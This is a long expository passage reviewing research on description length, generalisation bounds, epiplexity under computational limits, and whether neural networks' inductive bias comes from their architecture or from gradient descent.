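Combining several models has a similar effect. Qiu and colleagues trained groups of one, two, four and eight models, each with 77 million weights, on a single stream of data from one teacher. They generated the candidates from each group's averaged predictions. All the members of a group trained on the same batches, so one set of messages was enough to rebuild the whole group. Larger groups needed fewer bits to reach the final loss of a single model.

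These comparisons are between upper bounds, so they don't prove that a small model contains more information than a large one with the same loss. Rebuilding the large model also takes more computation. Qiu and colleagues think it's plausible that small models would compress further if the sender and receiver used more computation, for example by encoding the small models' training data with a larger model.

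### From a short code to a guarantee

A short description limits how much a model can overfit. Suppose losses range from 0 to Δ and there are n independent training examples. For a model chosen before anyone sees the data, the probability that its true loss exceeds its training loss by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²/Δ²). A model chosen afterwards might have a low training loss by chance, so the guarantee has to cover every model that the code can describe.

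To do this, we give a model with an L-bit description a failure probability of δ × 2⁻ᴸ. In a code where no message is the beginning of another, the terms 2⁻ᴸ add up to at most 1, so the total probability of failure is at most δ. Solving for ε gives a simple PAC-Bayes bound. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true loss ≤ training loss + Δ √((L ln 2 + ln (1/δ)) / 2n).

For a digit classifier with a description of 1,000 bits and 60,000 training images, the gap is at most 7.6 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence. Xu and Raginsky's limit is almost the same for 1,000 bits of mutual information, but it applies only to the average gap over many training sets. Description length is also easier to measure than mutual information.

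The tokens in a text aren't independent, so language models need a different bound. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues proved one in 2025. In the version that Qiu and colleagues use, it is

true loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C.

V is the number of possible tokens, Σ measures how unpredictably the loss varies from token to token, and C is L ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens, plus a tiny term for the confidence level. The bound applies to a version of the model whose predictions are slightly smoothed so that no token has a probability near zero.

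In their 2025 paper, Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 50,000 possible tokens, 20 training tokens per weight and weights rounded to 3 bits. They get a maximum gap of about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), including a small loss from rounding. The training loss is around 2 nats, and random guessing would give a loss of about 11. If the code used 1 bit per weight, with no rounding loss and the other figures unchanged, the maximum gap would be about 0.66 nats.

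In their own tests, Finzi and colleagues rounded the Pythia models to 4 bits. They also measured complexity with the prequential heuristic, which gave weaker limits at these model sizes, although the limits improved with scale. Those limits weren't guaranteed to hold, because the heuristic isn't a valid code length.

Qiu and colleagues put the requential length into the same bound and compared it with 4-bit rounding, idealised to cause no loss of accuracy. At 20 tokens per weight, the requential code gave tighter limits, which tightened further as the models grew. On the character text, the guaranteed gap fell to 0.26 nats for the model with 247 million weights. With data fixed at 2 billion tokens, the limit on the total loss for that text fell from 1.51 nats for 1.7 million weights to 1.38 for 247 million. Rounding was competitive only for small models trained on a lot of data.

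If the description length per weight keeps falling at the same rate, the guaranteed gap will eventually shrink to zero, but this extrapolates from models of up to a billion weights. Finzi and colleagues point out that an argument from training curves doesn't explain why the information grows so slowly, and that the curves could in principle have had a different shape.

The guarantee covers only the loss on each next token, given the contexts that occur in the training text. A model could satisfy it and still do badly on documents unlike any in that text. A bound that treats whole documents as the independent examples has far fewer examples. According to Finzi and colleagues, such a bound is useful only if the model is compressed more than a hundredfold, which severely degrades its performance.

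Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee about test error from the prequential heuristic. For deterministic training, the guarantee allows a test error of 100 per cent even if the heuristic is zero, because the formula includes the number of bits needed to specify which examples were in the training set. That many bits are enough to describe a set of answers that is right on every training example and wrong on every test example.

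### Distance from the shortest description

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their code describes the student, not the teacher. Applying it to an existing model requires training a student to imitate that model and then accepting the student as an approximate copy. The student may have nearly the same average loss but lack some rarely used ability, and then the code doesn't count the bits for that ability. Measuring the code's length also requires running the training process, whereas rounding a model's weights requires only the finished file.

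The code's length is only an upper bound on the length of the model's shortest description, and it never decreases as training continues. Suppose a model learns French and then trains on English until it forgets French. The messages that taught it French remain in the code, because the receiver has to repeat the whole training run. In an extreme case, training could return the model to its starting weights. The receiver would then need almost no message to reconstruct it, but the code would still include every bit sent during training. Qiu and colleagues regard removing forgotten information from the code as an open problem.

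A model can also have a description much shorter than the bound. For example, the game rules, training code and seed are enough to reproduce AlphaZero, but only if the receiver has enough compute to repeat the training.

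## The view that computation creates information for observers with limited computing power

Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the trained AlphaZero contains almost no information beyond its training code. On the fifth view, the information in an object depends on how much computing the observer can do, so a long computation can produce information that its inputs did not contain for that observer.

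### Earlier measures

Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth in 1988. As Finzi and colleagues summarize it, the depth of a string is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program takes to print it. A million zeros are shallow, since a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because their shortest program is hardly more than a copy of them. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep, since the only short program anyone knows for them has to play a vast number of games first. But depth counts steps instead of bits, and a long computation may produce nothing that can be learned. If someone encrypts a number, then keeps encrypting the result a trillion times, the final number is probably deep, yet it looks like coin flips.

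Moshe Koppel's sophistication, also from 1988, counts only the bits that describe an object's regularities. In one version, the sophistication of a string x is the lowest K(S) among the sets S that have x as a typical member, meaning that K(x|S) > log₂ |S| − c for a small allowance c. A million coin flips are typical of the set of all million-bit strings, which takes only about 30 bits to specify, plus a constant. A string of a million zeros is typical of the set containing only that string, which is just as easy to specify. Both strings therefore have low sophistication, although their Kolmogorov complexities differ enormously.

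Highly sophisticated strings exist, but nobody can prove that a particular string is one of them. Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, above which it can't prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string. The same limit applies to sophistication. Finzi and colleagues add that many intricate things are simple given unlimited computing power. Two fluids form complicated swirls as they mix, but a short program could reproduce the swirls from suitable starting conditions if it ran for long enough.

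Simply adding a time limit to sophistication doesn't work. Koppel's definition splits a description into a program and its data, and counts only the program. The program must halt on any data. This excludes a short general-purpose interpreter with everything else placed in the data, because an interpreter never halts on data that encode an endless computation. Finzi and colleagues show that a time limit makes this requirement ineffective, because an interpreter with a timer always halts. It can then serve as the program for every string, so every string gets the same low score.

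*A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020), by Yilun Xu and colleagues, limits the observer to a chosen family of predictive models. It defines the entropy of a variable as the lowest average loss that any model in the family can reach on it. If no model in the family can break a cipher, an encrypted letter contains no usable information about the original, and decrypting it creates some. The measure can therefore violate the data processing inequality. Finzi and colleagues object that the family limits the time it takes to run a model but not the time it takes to find one, so finding the best model may require infinite data or computing. They also object that the measure covers only what stays unpredictable, whereas they want to measure what the model has learned.

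### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed putting the time limit on the two-part description instead. Let X be a random dataset and T a limit on running time. A program P qualifies if, within T steps, it can calculate the probability of any given dataset and can also generate random datasets with those probabilities. Among the qualifying programs, P* is the one that minimises

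|P| + E[log₂ (1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits it takes to encode the data with that program. The epiplexity of X is S_T(X) = |P*|, and its time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log₂ (1/P*(X))]. If two programs tie, the shorter one counts.

Suppose there are only three possible programs for a dataset of a million bits.

| Program | Length in bits | Bits for the data | Total | Steps |
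|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every bit as a coin flip | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 1 million |
| Look up common patterns | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 | 1 billion |
| Simulate the source | 2,000 | 600,000 | 602,000 | 1 trillion |

With a limit of 10 million steps, only the first program qualifies, so the epiplexity is 100 bits. With 10 billion steps, the second program has the smallest total, and the epiplexity is 50,000 bits. With 10 trillion steps, the epiplexity falls to 2,000 bits. Extra time can raise or lower the epiplexity, but it never increases the total, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one.

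Coin flips have almost no epiplexity under this definition, because other programs can hardly improve on the first program in the table. A repeating pattern has almost none either, because a tiny program predicts it.

The definition doesn't limit the time spent searching for the best program. A program can contain finished weights, all of which count towards its length, or code that trains the weights, in which case the training counts towards its running time.

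Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They estimate |P| with the requential code or, more roughly, with the prequential heuristic. Training a network of N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running it on a dataset of M tokens takes about 2NM more. If N is 100 million and D and M are both 2 billion, the total is about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. For each compute budget, they look for the N and D that give the shortest total description.

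### A short seed with a long output

A pseudorandom generator is a program, G, that stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that look like coin flips. No test that runs in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) can tell the two apart with more than a tiny advantage, ε. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, though modern cryptography depends on them. If they do, Finzi and colleagues prove that for any polynomial time limit

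n − 2 − nε < H(output) ≤ n + c and S(output) ≤ c + nε,

where H and S are the time-bounded entropy and the epiplexity.

Suppose a 256-bit seed produces a million-bit output, with an advantage of one in a trillion. The theorem concerns what happens as seeds get longer, so these figures are only illustrative. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole output. Its time-bounded entropy is about a million bits, and its epiplexity is at most a constant.

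The proof turns any good model of the output into a test. Probabilities add up to 1, so a model can give a probability of 2^(−(n−t)) or more to at most 2^(n−t) strings, a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of all n-bit strings. Real coin flips produce one of these favoured strings with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. The generator does so with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε, because otherwise checking whether a string is favoured would be a fast way to tell its output from coin flips. Adding up these bounds for every t shows that no fast model saves more than about 1 + nε bits on average. This saving is too small to offset the length of a long program, so the best program is short.

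The seed alone has a time-bounded entropy of about k bits. Running G, which is deterministic, therefore adds at least n − k − nε bits, minus a constant.

This seems to conflict with the classical rule K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, which comes from joining a program for x to a program for f. The joined program can still generate outputs quickly by drawing a seed and stretching it. But a qualifying program must also calculate the probability of any given output, which requires counting the seeds that produce it. There are about 10⁷⁷ seeds of 256 bits. An observer with unlimited time can try them all, so the extra entropy disappears for that observer.

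Finzi and colleagues also show that a classical limit still holds when a short, fast program can undo a one-to-one transformation. Such a transformation raises the total of S and H by at most the length of that program plus a constant, provided the time limit is extended to cover running the program. They conclude that people who want to create interesting synthetic data should avoid transformations that are easy to reverse.

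The result also requires the observer not to know the seed. If the seed is fixed and known, a program that contains it and runs G describes the whole output in about 256 bits plus a constant.

However, nobody can learn from the information that the generator creates. According to the theorem, the output has almost no structure, so the theorem only weakly supports the claim that computation can create something worth learning.

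The proven bounds on structure are much smaller. Finzi and colleagues prove that some data have high epiplexity, again assuming standard cryptography. The data are a random string x followed by F(x), where F is a scrambling function with a secret key of m bits. A program that contains the key predicts F(x) perfectly from x. There are too few short programs to cover every possible key, so for at least one key, every program of up to log₂ m bits gives a longer total description than a program that stores the key. For that key, the epiplexity is therefore more than log₂ m bits. For a trillion bits of data, this guarantees a little under 40 bits of structure.

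That is a lower bound, and the true epiplexity in this example could be anything up to about m bits. Still, the structure here is a key that someone put in, so the proof doesn't show that computation created it. Finzi and colleagues think the epiplexity of a program's output can probably exceed the program's length by any amount, but they haven't proved it. The case for created structure therefore depends mainly on experiments.

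### Three rules for a row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The update rule is therefore a Boolean function of three inputs, and there are 256 such rules. In the standard numbering, rule 150 returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.

Finzi and colleagues chose three other rules and ran each for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the final row from the starting row. The networks had one to nine layers, and the dataset for each rule contained 100 million tokens of final rows.

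| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Makes no progress | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex moving patterns | Falls slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy to predict because each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and the row has only shifted 48 places. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide, and a network can learn to predict some of them.

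The three rules do not differ by the classical measures. Under each rule, the starting row determines the final row, so the conditional entropy is zero, and a few lines of code can compute the final row. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn very different amounts from data produced by nearly identical programs.

It is weaker evidence about epiplexity as Finzi and colleagues define it. At one token per cell, 100 million tokens make about 1.6 million rows, and applying a rule 48 times to all of them takes about 5 billion cell updates. Running even the smallest of their transformers on the same data takes hundreds of billions of operations, so a short program that just applies the rule fits easily within the compute budget. Under the definition as written, all three rules should therefore have almost no epiplexity and no time-bounded entropy.

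The measured values describe what a transformer learns when it must predict the final row directly. Predicting fewer steps is easier, and in another test transformers predicted eight steps of rule 30 as well as theoretically possible. In a later experiment with rule 54, networks that could write out the intermediate rows apparently found the short exact solution once they had enough compute. Finzi and colleagues mention in a footnote that the definition could cover only the models that a given training procedure can reach. That would fit the experiments better, but epiplexity would then depend on the training procedure as well as on the data and the compute budget.

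### Chess with the final board first

In Shannon's theory, the order of the data doesn't affect the total information, since H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y). For an observer with limited computing power, order can matter a great deal. Two large primes are easy to multiply, so an observer who sees the primes first can predict their product. If the product comes first, the primes look random to an observer who can't factor it.

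Finzi and colleagues prove a version of this for one-way permutations, which are one-to-one functions that are quick to compute but that fast programs have only a negligible chance of inverting. If X is a random string of n bits and Y is the function's output, the time-bounded entropy of the hard order exceeds that of the easy order by more than any fixed multiple of log n, for large enough n. A fast model therefore can't both predict such a function accurately in the forward direction and make reverse predictions that agree with Bayes' rule. In the test with eight steps of rule 30, the transformers' loss stayed above the theoretical minimum when they had to recover the starting row from the final one.

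For a more natural example, Finzi and colleagues used records of games from Lichess, an online chess site. They arranged the data in two ways, with each game's moves either before or after its final position. The moves determine the final position, so by Shannon's measure both versions contain the same information. Working out the position from the moves is routine, but predicting moves that lead to a given position requires some idea of what could have happened in between.

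The models, with 1 million to 160 million weights, had a higher loss and a higher estimated epiplexity when the position came first. Both differences disappeared at small computing budgets. Finzi and colleagues suggest that at those budgets the models learned only surface statistics that are the same in either order.

They then trained models of 10 million weights from each group on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. On difficult chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best next moves, the two groups were about equally accurate. On position evaluation, where the model sorts positions into nine classes from clearly lost to clearly won, the models that had seen the position first were significantly more accurate. Their training loss had been higher, so loss alone would not have predicted this result.

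Finzi and colleagues attribute this to a richer internal representation of the board. But the format could also explain it, because the evaluation examples give a position and then the answer, and so resemble the games with the position first. Models trained on the other order had learned to write out a position at the end of a game, but never to start from one. The puzzles consist of moves, and on those the models trained with the position first had no advantage. A test with the position in the middle of the record, or with evaluation examples that begin with moves, would help separate the two explanations.

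### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using the requential code and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. (The main text and appendix give 5 billion tokens, but one caption says 1 billion.) Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99 per cent of it was time-bounded entropy, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Even for text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total.

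Qiu and colleagues ranked datasets in the same way, by the length of the requential code for a model trained for one pass over 5 billion tokens. Uniformly random strings and simple repeating strings both had little structure, as they should under any sensible measure. Images had a substantial amount and text had the most. The prequential code, which also has to encode the data's randomness, gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text. The two papers share several authors and both use the requential code, so their agreement about text and images is not independent confirmation.

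Comparing images and text per token is also somewhat arbitrary. Five billion pixels make about 4.9 million of these images, while 5 billion characters fill several thousand long books, and there is no obvious reason to treat these as equal amounts of data. Epiplexity normally grows with the size of the dataset, so counting more or fewer pixels as equivalent to one character would narrow or widen the gap.

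Estimates of epiplexity also depend on how the data is represented. Finzi and colleagues extended the comparison to a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ operations by combining the prequential heuristic with published formulas for how loss falls during training. Language again had the highest epiplexity, but the estimate for images rose considerably when the tokens were codes for larger visual patterns instead of single pixels. Video had less structure and less randomness than images of the same resolution, probably because consecutive frames are so similar.

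### How far to trust the estimates

Any two-part description someone finds puts an upper limit on the shortest total length, but it doesn't limit either part on its own, so an estimate of epiplexity can be too high or too low. Suppose the time limit in the three-program example is 10 trillion steps, which makes the correct epiplexity 2,000 bits. A researcher who hasn't thought of simulating the source will report 50,000 bits, and one who knows only the coin-flip program will report 100.

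Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they use one type of network and one type of training, and can try only a limited number of settings. They expect the resulting errors to be too small in most cases to change the ranking of datasets that clearly differ. That expectation is plausible for text and images, since nobody knows a short program that generates either with a realistic amount of computation. It is less convincing for automata, where such a program exists and most of the networks didn't find it.

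Any reported figure for epiplexity also has to include the computing budget. Using typical values for how fast loss falls, Finzi and colleagues calculate that at small budgets epiplexity grows roughly as the 0.19th power of computing, so ten times as much computing raises it by about 55 per cent. For a fixed dataset, epiplexity eventually levels off as the budget grows. At still larger budgets it could in principle collapse, because a short program might generate natural data by simulating the laws of physics from the beginning. Finzi and colleagues think this would take more computing than any physically possible observer has.

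Structure can also be useless for the task at hand. A network that has learned a lot about chess openings is probably no better at reading X-rays. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task, since the measure doesn't depend on what the structure is about.

They do report one encouraging result from language models trained with Adaptive Data Optimization, which shifts training towards the parts of a dataset where loss is falling fastest. In experiments by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, models of 1.3 billion weights trained this way did better on a set of seven tasks, and on two other collections of text, than models trained on the usual mixture. These models also had a higher estimated epiplexity. But this was the prequential estimate, which measures the area under the loss curve, and choosing data whose loss falls quickly tends to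 increase that area. One comparison also can't show that epiplexity caused the improvement.

A later paper, *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026), narrows the measure to deal with this problem and applies it to investors with limited computing power. Its version measures how much a dataset shortens the description of one chosen target, such as future returns, beyond what a benchmark model achieves, after subtracting the bits that describe the new model. Raw epiplexity would also count learned market patterns that have nothing to do with returns. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't test whether the narrower measure predicts profits. Noguer i Alonso emphasises that the result depends on the representation and the computing budget, and describes the underlying idea as closest to sophistication with a limited budget.

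### Are the classical theorems wrong?

The classical theorems still hold, and epiplexity measures a different quantity. A pseudorandom generator that expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the output contains at most 256 bits of information about the seed, or about anything connected to the output only through the seed. But a time-limited observer needs more bits to describe the output than to describe the seed.

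The difference can be large in mathematics. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (dated 2025, which must be a mistake because it discusses the 2026 paper) considers all the theorems that the proof-checking program Lean accepts. A short program can list them by generating every possible string and keeping those that pass the check, so the collection has almost no structure by the classical measure. But that program would take far too long to reach an interesting theorem. Someone with limited time does better with a longer program that contains frequently used results and methods, and those extra bits count as epiplexity.

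The created information can disappear if the observer learns how the data was generated. Noguer i Alonso gives the example of a program that simulates financial crises. A model given only the simulated prices may have to learn how falling prices force investors to sell, which pushes prices down further. If the observer also has the simulator's code and enough computing power to run it, the epiplexity of the same prices can fall sharply.

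The same is true of a trained network. The first view and the fifth agree that someone with all the inputs and enough time to repeat the training needs practically no further bits. Someone with the same inputs but only a hundredth of the computing can't repeat the training, and may need a long message to obtain a model as good. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), which Finzi and colleagues cite, Achille and Soatto make the related argument that what a system learned from past data helps it solve new tasks mainly by reducing the time it needs, rather than its uncertainty.

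## Does the structure come from the architecture or from training?

Many functions fit a network's training examples, and the one it learns usually also works on new examples. One explanation is that the architecture favours functions that work on new examples, because far more weight settings compute them than compute the ones that fail. Another is that gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, tends to reach good settings even if they are rare.

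To separate the effect of the architecture from that of training, researchers replace gradient descent with guess and check. They draw random weights until a network fits the training data, then test it on new examples. If networks found this way do about as well as trained ones, the architecture supplied the inductive bias and gradient descent only found a solution quickly. According to the volume hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more of the space than those that don't.

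Suppose a million random networks include 5,000 that give the right labels for the six known rows of the three-input table. Four functions fit those labels, so an architecture with no preference among them would produce each one about 1,250 times. If 4,000 of the 5,000 networks compute "exactly one 1", the architecture strongly favours that function. If gradient descent also ends with it 80 per cent of the time, it has added no preference of its own. If gradient descent ends with it 99 per cent of the time, it has. (The "architecture" here includes the distribution of the random weights, usually the one that training programs use for starting weights.)

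Guess and check is far too slow for ordinary training sets. If random networks gave random answers, fitting just 100 yes-or-no labels would take about 10³⁰ draws. So experiments use tiny training sets or replace the draws with a formula.

### How much the labels have to settle

The measure that Bernstein and Yue use, log₂ N − log₂ K, is the same as log₂ (1/P), where P is the probability that a random network fits all the training labels. This probability also limits the errors of such networks on new data. With n independent examples and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the average error of all the networks that fit is at most

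(ln (1/P) + ln (2n/δ)) / (n − 1).

Suppose there are 10,000 examples and only one random network in 10²⁰⁰ fits them all. Random sampling would be hopeless as a way to find one, but with 99 per cent confidence, the networks that fit have an average error of at most 4.8 per cent on new examples. If a random network's labels were independent coin tosses, the probability P of fitting all n examples would be 2⁻ⁿ, and the limit would be about 69 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

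Bernstein and Yue calculate P for infinitely wide networks. For a fixed set of inputs, the outputs of such a network, over random draws of its weights, follow a joint bell curve. The architecture determines how strongly the outputs for any two inputs are correlated. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero whenever their input is negative), the correlation is

h(t) = (1/π) [√(1 − t²) + t(π − arccos t)],

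where t is the similarity of the two inputs, from −1 to 1. Deeper networks apply h again for each extra layer.

For two images with a similarity of 0.9, a random network's outputs have a correlation of about 0.91, so it puts both images in the same class about 86 per cent of the time. If they belong to the same class, the network gives both the right label with probability 0.43, and fitting them takes 1.2 bits instead of 2. If they belong to different classes, fitting them takes 3.9 bits. The architecture therefore reduces the number of bits needed when similar inputs have the same label, and increases it when they don't.

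Bernstein and Yue compared the resulting limits on error with the errors of trained seven-layer networks on three tasks: distinguishing zeros from ones, distinguishing odd digits from even ones, and fitting random labels. The limits were well above the networks' actual errors, but they were better than chance on the two real tasks and lower on the easier one. On random labels the limits were worse than chance, as they should be, even though gradient descent fitted those labels almost perfectly. This is good evidence that random networks suit handwritten digits. But the limits describe typical solutions, and gradient descent could find atypical ones.

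### Gradient descent against random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether the structure comes from the architecture or from training. They used 10,000 images to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each to tell odd digits from even ones. They did this a million times, each from new starting weights, and recorded how the network labelled 100 test images each time. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label these images, and more than half of them get between 47 and 53 images wrong.

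Random networks that fit 10,000 labels couldn't be found, so a million random samples were taken from the formula for infinitely wide networks instead. Gradient descent and random sampling gave very similar results. A few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of the results for each method, and the probabilities of the common ones usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Gradient descent had a slightly higher average error, at 1.88 per cent compared with 1.61 per cent for random sampling.

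The results were similar for clothing images, film reviews and several variants of gradient descent. On a small set of radar measurements, random sampling had an error of 5.41 per cent, against 4.59 for Adam, a variant of gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture supplies most of the inductive bias and that the choice of optimiser has a smaller effect.

This is strong evidence for wide networks on easy tasks, but weaker evidence for ordinary networks, because the formula assumes infinite width. Mingard and colleagues mention a 2020 study by Wenzel and colleagues that sampled networks of finite width and found larger differences from gradient descent.

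Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran experiments using guess and check. According to the summary in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025), random networks that fit the training data generalised about as well as trained ones, and wider networks did better. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, pointed to confounding factors in those experiments and reached a different conclusion. In their tests with few training examples, extra width helped networks trained by gradient descent but not random ones, so they attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent. Extra depth harmed both kinds about equally, which they attribute to the architecture. But deeper networks usually generalise better in practice, and Alexander and colleagues note that Peleg and Hein hedge their result on depth.

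### A case where gradient descent is necessary

Alexander and colleagues avoid such confounding factors by proving theorems about a simpler problem, filling in a table of numbers from a few measurements. Suppose every row of a 5 × 5 table is a multiple of the same row. The table has 25 entries but only nine independent numbers, so 15 measurements can be enough to fill it in if we assume this pattern. Without that assumption, the same measurements leave ten numbers undetermined.

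The model in this problem is a product of matrices, with an optional activation function (a function applied to each entry) between them. The width is the size of the inner matrices, and the depth is the number of matrices. All the models are wide enough to produce any table, so their width doesn't force them to use the pattern.

The first theorem covers activation functions for which flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. This includes the linear case, which effectively has no activation function. As the width grows, the entries of a random product become independent. The 15 measurements then contain no information about the ten undetermined numbers, so guess and check does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from very small starting weights recovers the table in the linear case with two matrices. So in at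 least one problem, the architecture isn't enough and gradient descent supplies the bias.

Depth has the opposite effect. In the linear case, a product of many random matrices, with weights scaled to keep its size the same, is close to a table whose rows are all multiples of one row. When the true table has this form, the chance that guess and check fits the measurements but gets the rest badly wrong falls at least as fast as 1/depth. In experiments on 5 × 5 tables with 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh activations, but less well with Leaky ReLU, which the theorems don't cover.

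Very wide random networks fail here but do well on digits, probably because the inputs differ. The proof treats each column of the table as the network's output for an input with a single 1 in it. These inputs have no similarity to each other, so a wide random network of this kind gives them unrelated outputs. Images of the same digit resemble each other, and a random network tends to give them the same label. An infinitely wide random network can generalise only if the similarities built into its architecture suit the task.

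Alexander and colleagues acknowledge limits to the theorems. The result on width assumes a fixed tolerance for how closely a network must fit the data, and a stricter tolerance might restore good generalisation at any given width. The result on depth assumes that the true table has the simple form that deep products favour.

### Small networks inside large ones

In *Deep lifts* (October 2026), the newest theoretical work, Madhow and Wang give a reason why random sampling can succeed. They consider ReLU networks whose weights are drawn uniformly at random from a bounded range, and keep only the networks that fit the data. They assume that a much smaller network could compute the true function. Buzaglo and colleagues proved a similar result in 2024 for weights restricted to a finite set of values.

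Suppose the large network has ten layers of 1,000 units, or about 10 million weights, and a network with ten units per layer would be enough. The large network can contain a copy of the small one in ten of the units in each layer. The other 990 units must stay at zero, which requires strongly negative biases (constants added to their inputs) and small weights on the connections from the first ten. But the weights on connections leaving those 990 units can take any value, because they multiply zeros. Only about 1 per cent of the weights are constrained, so copies of the small network take up far more of the weight space than they would if all 10 million weights were constrained.

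Bad networks become rarer as the data grow. A network that is wrong on a fraction t of new cases fits n random examples with a probability of at most (1 − t)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−tn). With enough examples, the copies therefore outnumber the bad networks that happen to fit. Madhow and Wang show that the error is then at most roughly

wdWD / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms, where w and d are the width and depth of the small network and W and D those of the large one.

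The constants matter a lot. If each constrained weight in the example must lie within one 20,000th of its range, the argument requires about 110 million examples to guarantee an error below 1 per cent. That is a hundredth of the number required if every weight were constrained, but still 11 times the number of weights. The limit also rises with the width of the large network, so the result is consistent with Alexander and colleagues' proof that very wide networks fail.

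Madhow and Wang also allow some training labels to be wrong. The random network has to reproduce the wrong labels, but it can still match the true function on most new cases. This guarantee is weak for wide networks because the limit on the error is roughly the share of wrong labels multiplied by the width. At a width of 1,000, one wrong label in a thousand makes it useless. They describe random sampling as an unrealistic way to learn and use it to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser.

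### Language models before training

A network with random weights can also favour simple outputs before it sees any training data. Goldblum and colleagues generated a million sequences of ten binary digits with untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, drawing new random weights for each sequence. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has a complexity of 1 and 0101010101 has a complexity of 2. The probability of a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose. Untrained models also predicted the next digit of simple sequences better than chance, although by the no-free-lunch theorem their average accuracy over all sequences must be 50 per cent.

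For sequences of 100 digits, Goldblum and colleagues compared the average complexity before and after training on text. Coin flips average 98.36.

| Size of GPT-2 | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

The untrained models differ from coin flips by less than 0.4, and training accounts for about 99 per cent of the total reduction. By this measure, most of the preference for simple sequences came from training. However, the average can be small even when the bias is strong. A reduction of 0.36 could arise if about four untrained models in 1,000 repeated a single digit and the rest behaved like coin flips. Coin flips produce such a sequence only about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

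In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues trained small convolutional networks, a type designed for images, on tables of data. They turned each column of a table into a pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no particular connection. The networks still learned to predict things like flight delays, and they were compressible enough that a bound based on their description length accounted for most of their performance on new cases.

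The bias of these networks is therefore useful well beyond images. But the experiment can't show whether the bias came from the architecture or from training, because the networks were trained with gradient descent. Goldblum and colleagues attribute it mostly to the architecture, partly because of the experiments by Chiang and colleagues that Peleg and Hein dispute.

### The chance of drawing a trained language model

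Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, extend the volume approach to a working language model, Pythia 31M, which has about 31 million weights. They estimate a probability of one in 10 to the power 360 million that a random draw from the starting distribution lands near the trained weights. "Near" means that the outputs differ from the trained model's by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence.

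Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights, pick a random direction and measure how far they can go before the outputs change too much. If r is this distance and N is the number of weights, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of rᴺ over all directions. With 31 million weights, a direction that is 1 per cent longer than another contributes about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much. A few random directions almost certainly miss the ones that contribute most, so the simple estimate is millions of orders of magnitude too small. They reduce the error by sampling more often in directions where the outputs change slowly, which they identify using information that the optimiser already records.

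Their estimate is equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. Storing each weight at full precision takes only 32 bits, so the estimate is a very loose upper limit on how much the model has learned. The method tends to underestimate the size of the region, and some trained weights may have moved to values that were unlikely at the start. It also covers only one region, although reordering the hidden units gives the same function elsewhere in weight space.

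Comparisons between regions are more informative than the absolute figure. Scherlis and Belrose found that the region around a language model shrinks during training, as it should if the model is becoming more complex. Regions were also smaller around networks that had overfitted than around networks that generalised well. These results fit the volume hypothesis, but they don't show that gradient descent picks regions in proportion to their size. Scherlis and Belrose think gradient descent probably doesn't sample individual weight settings in proportion to their starting probability and fit to the data. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending up in a region depends on the region's total volume.

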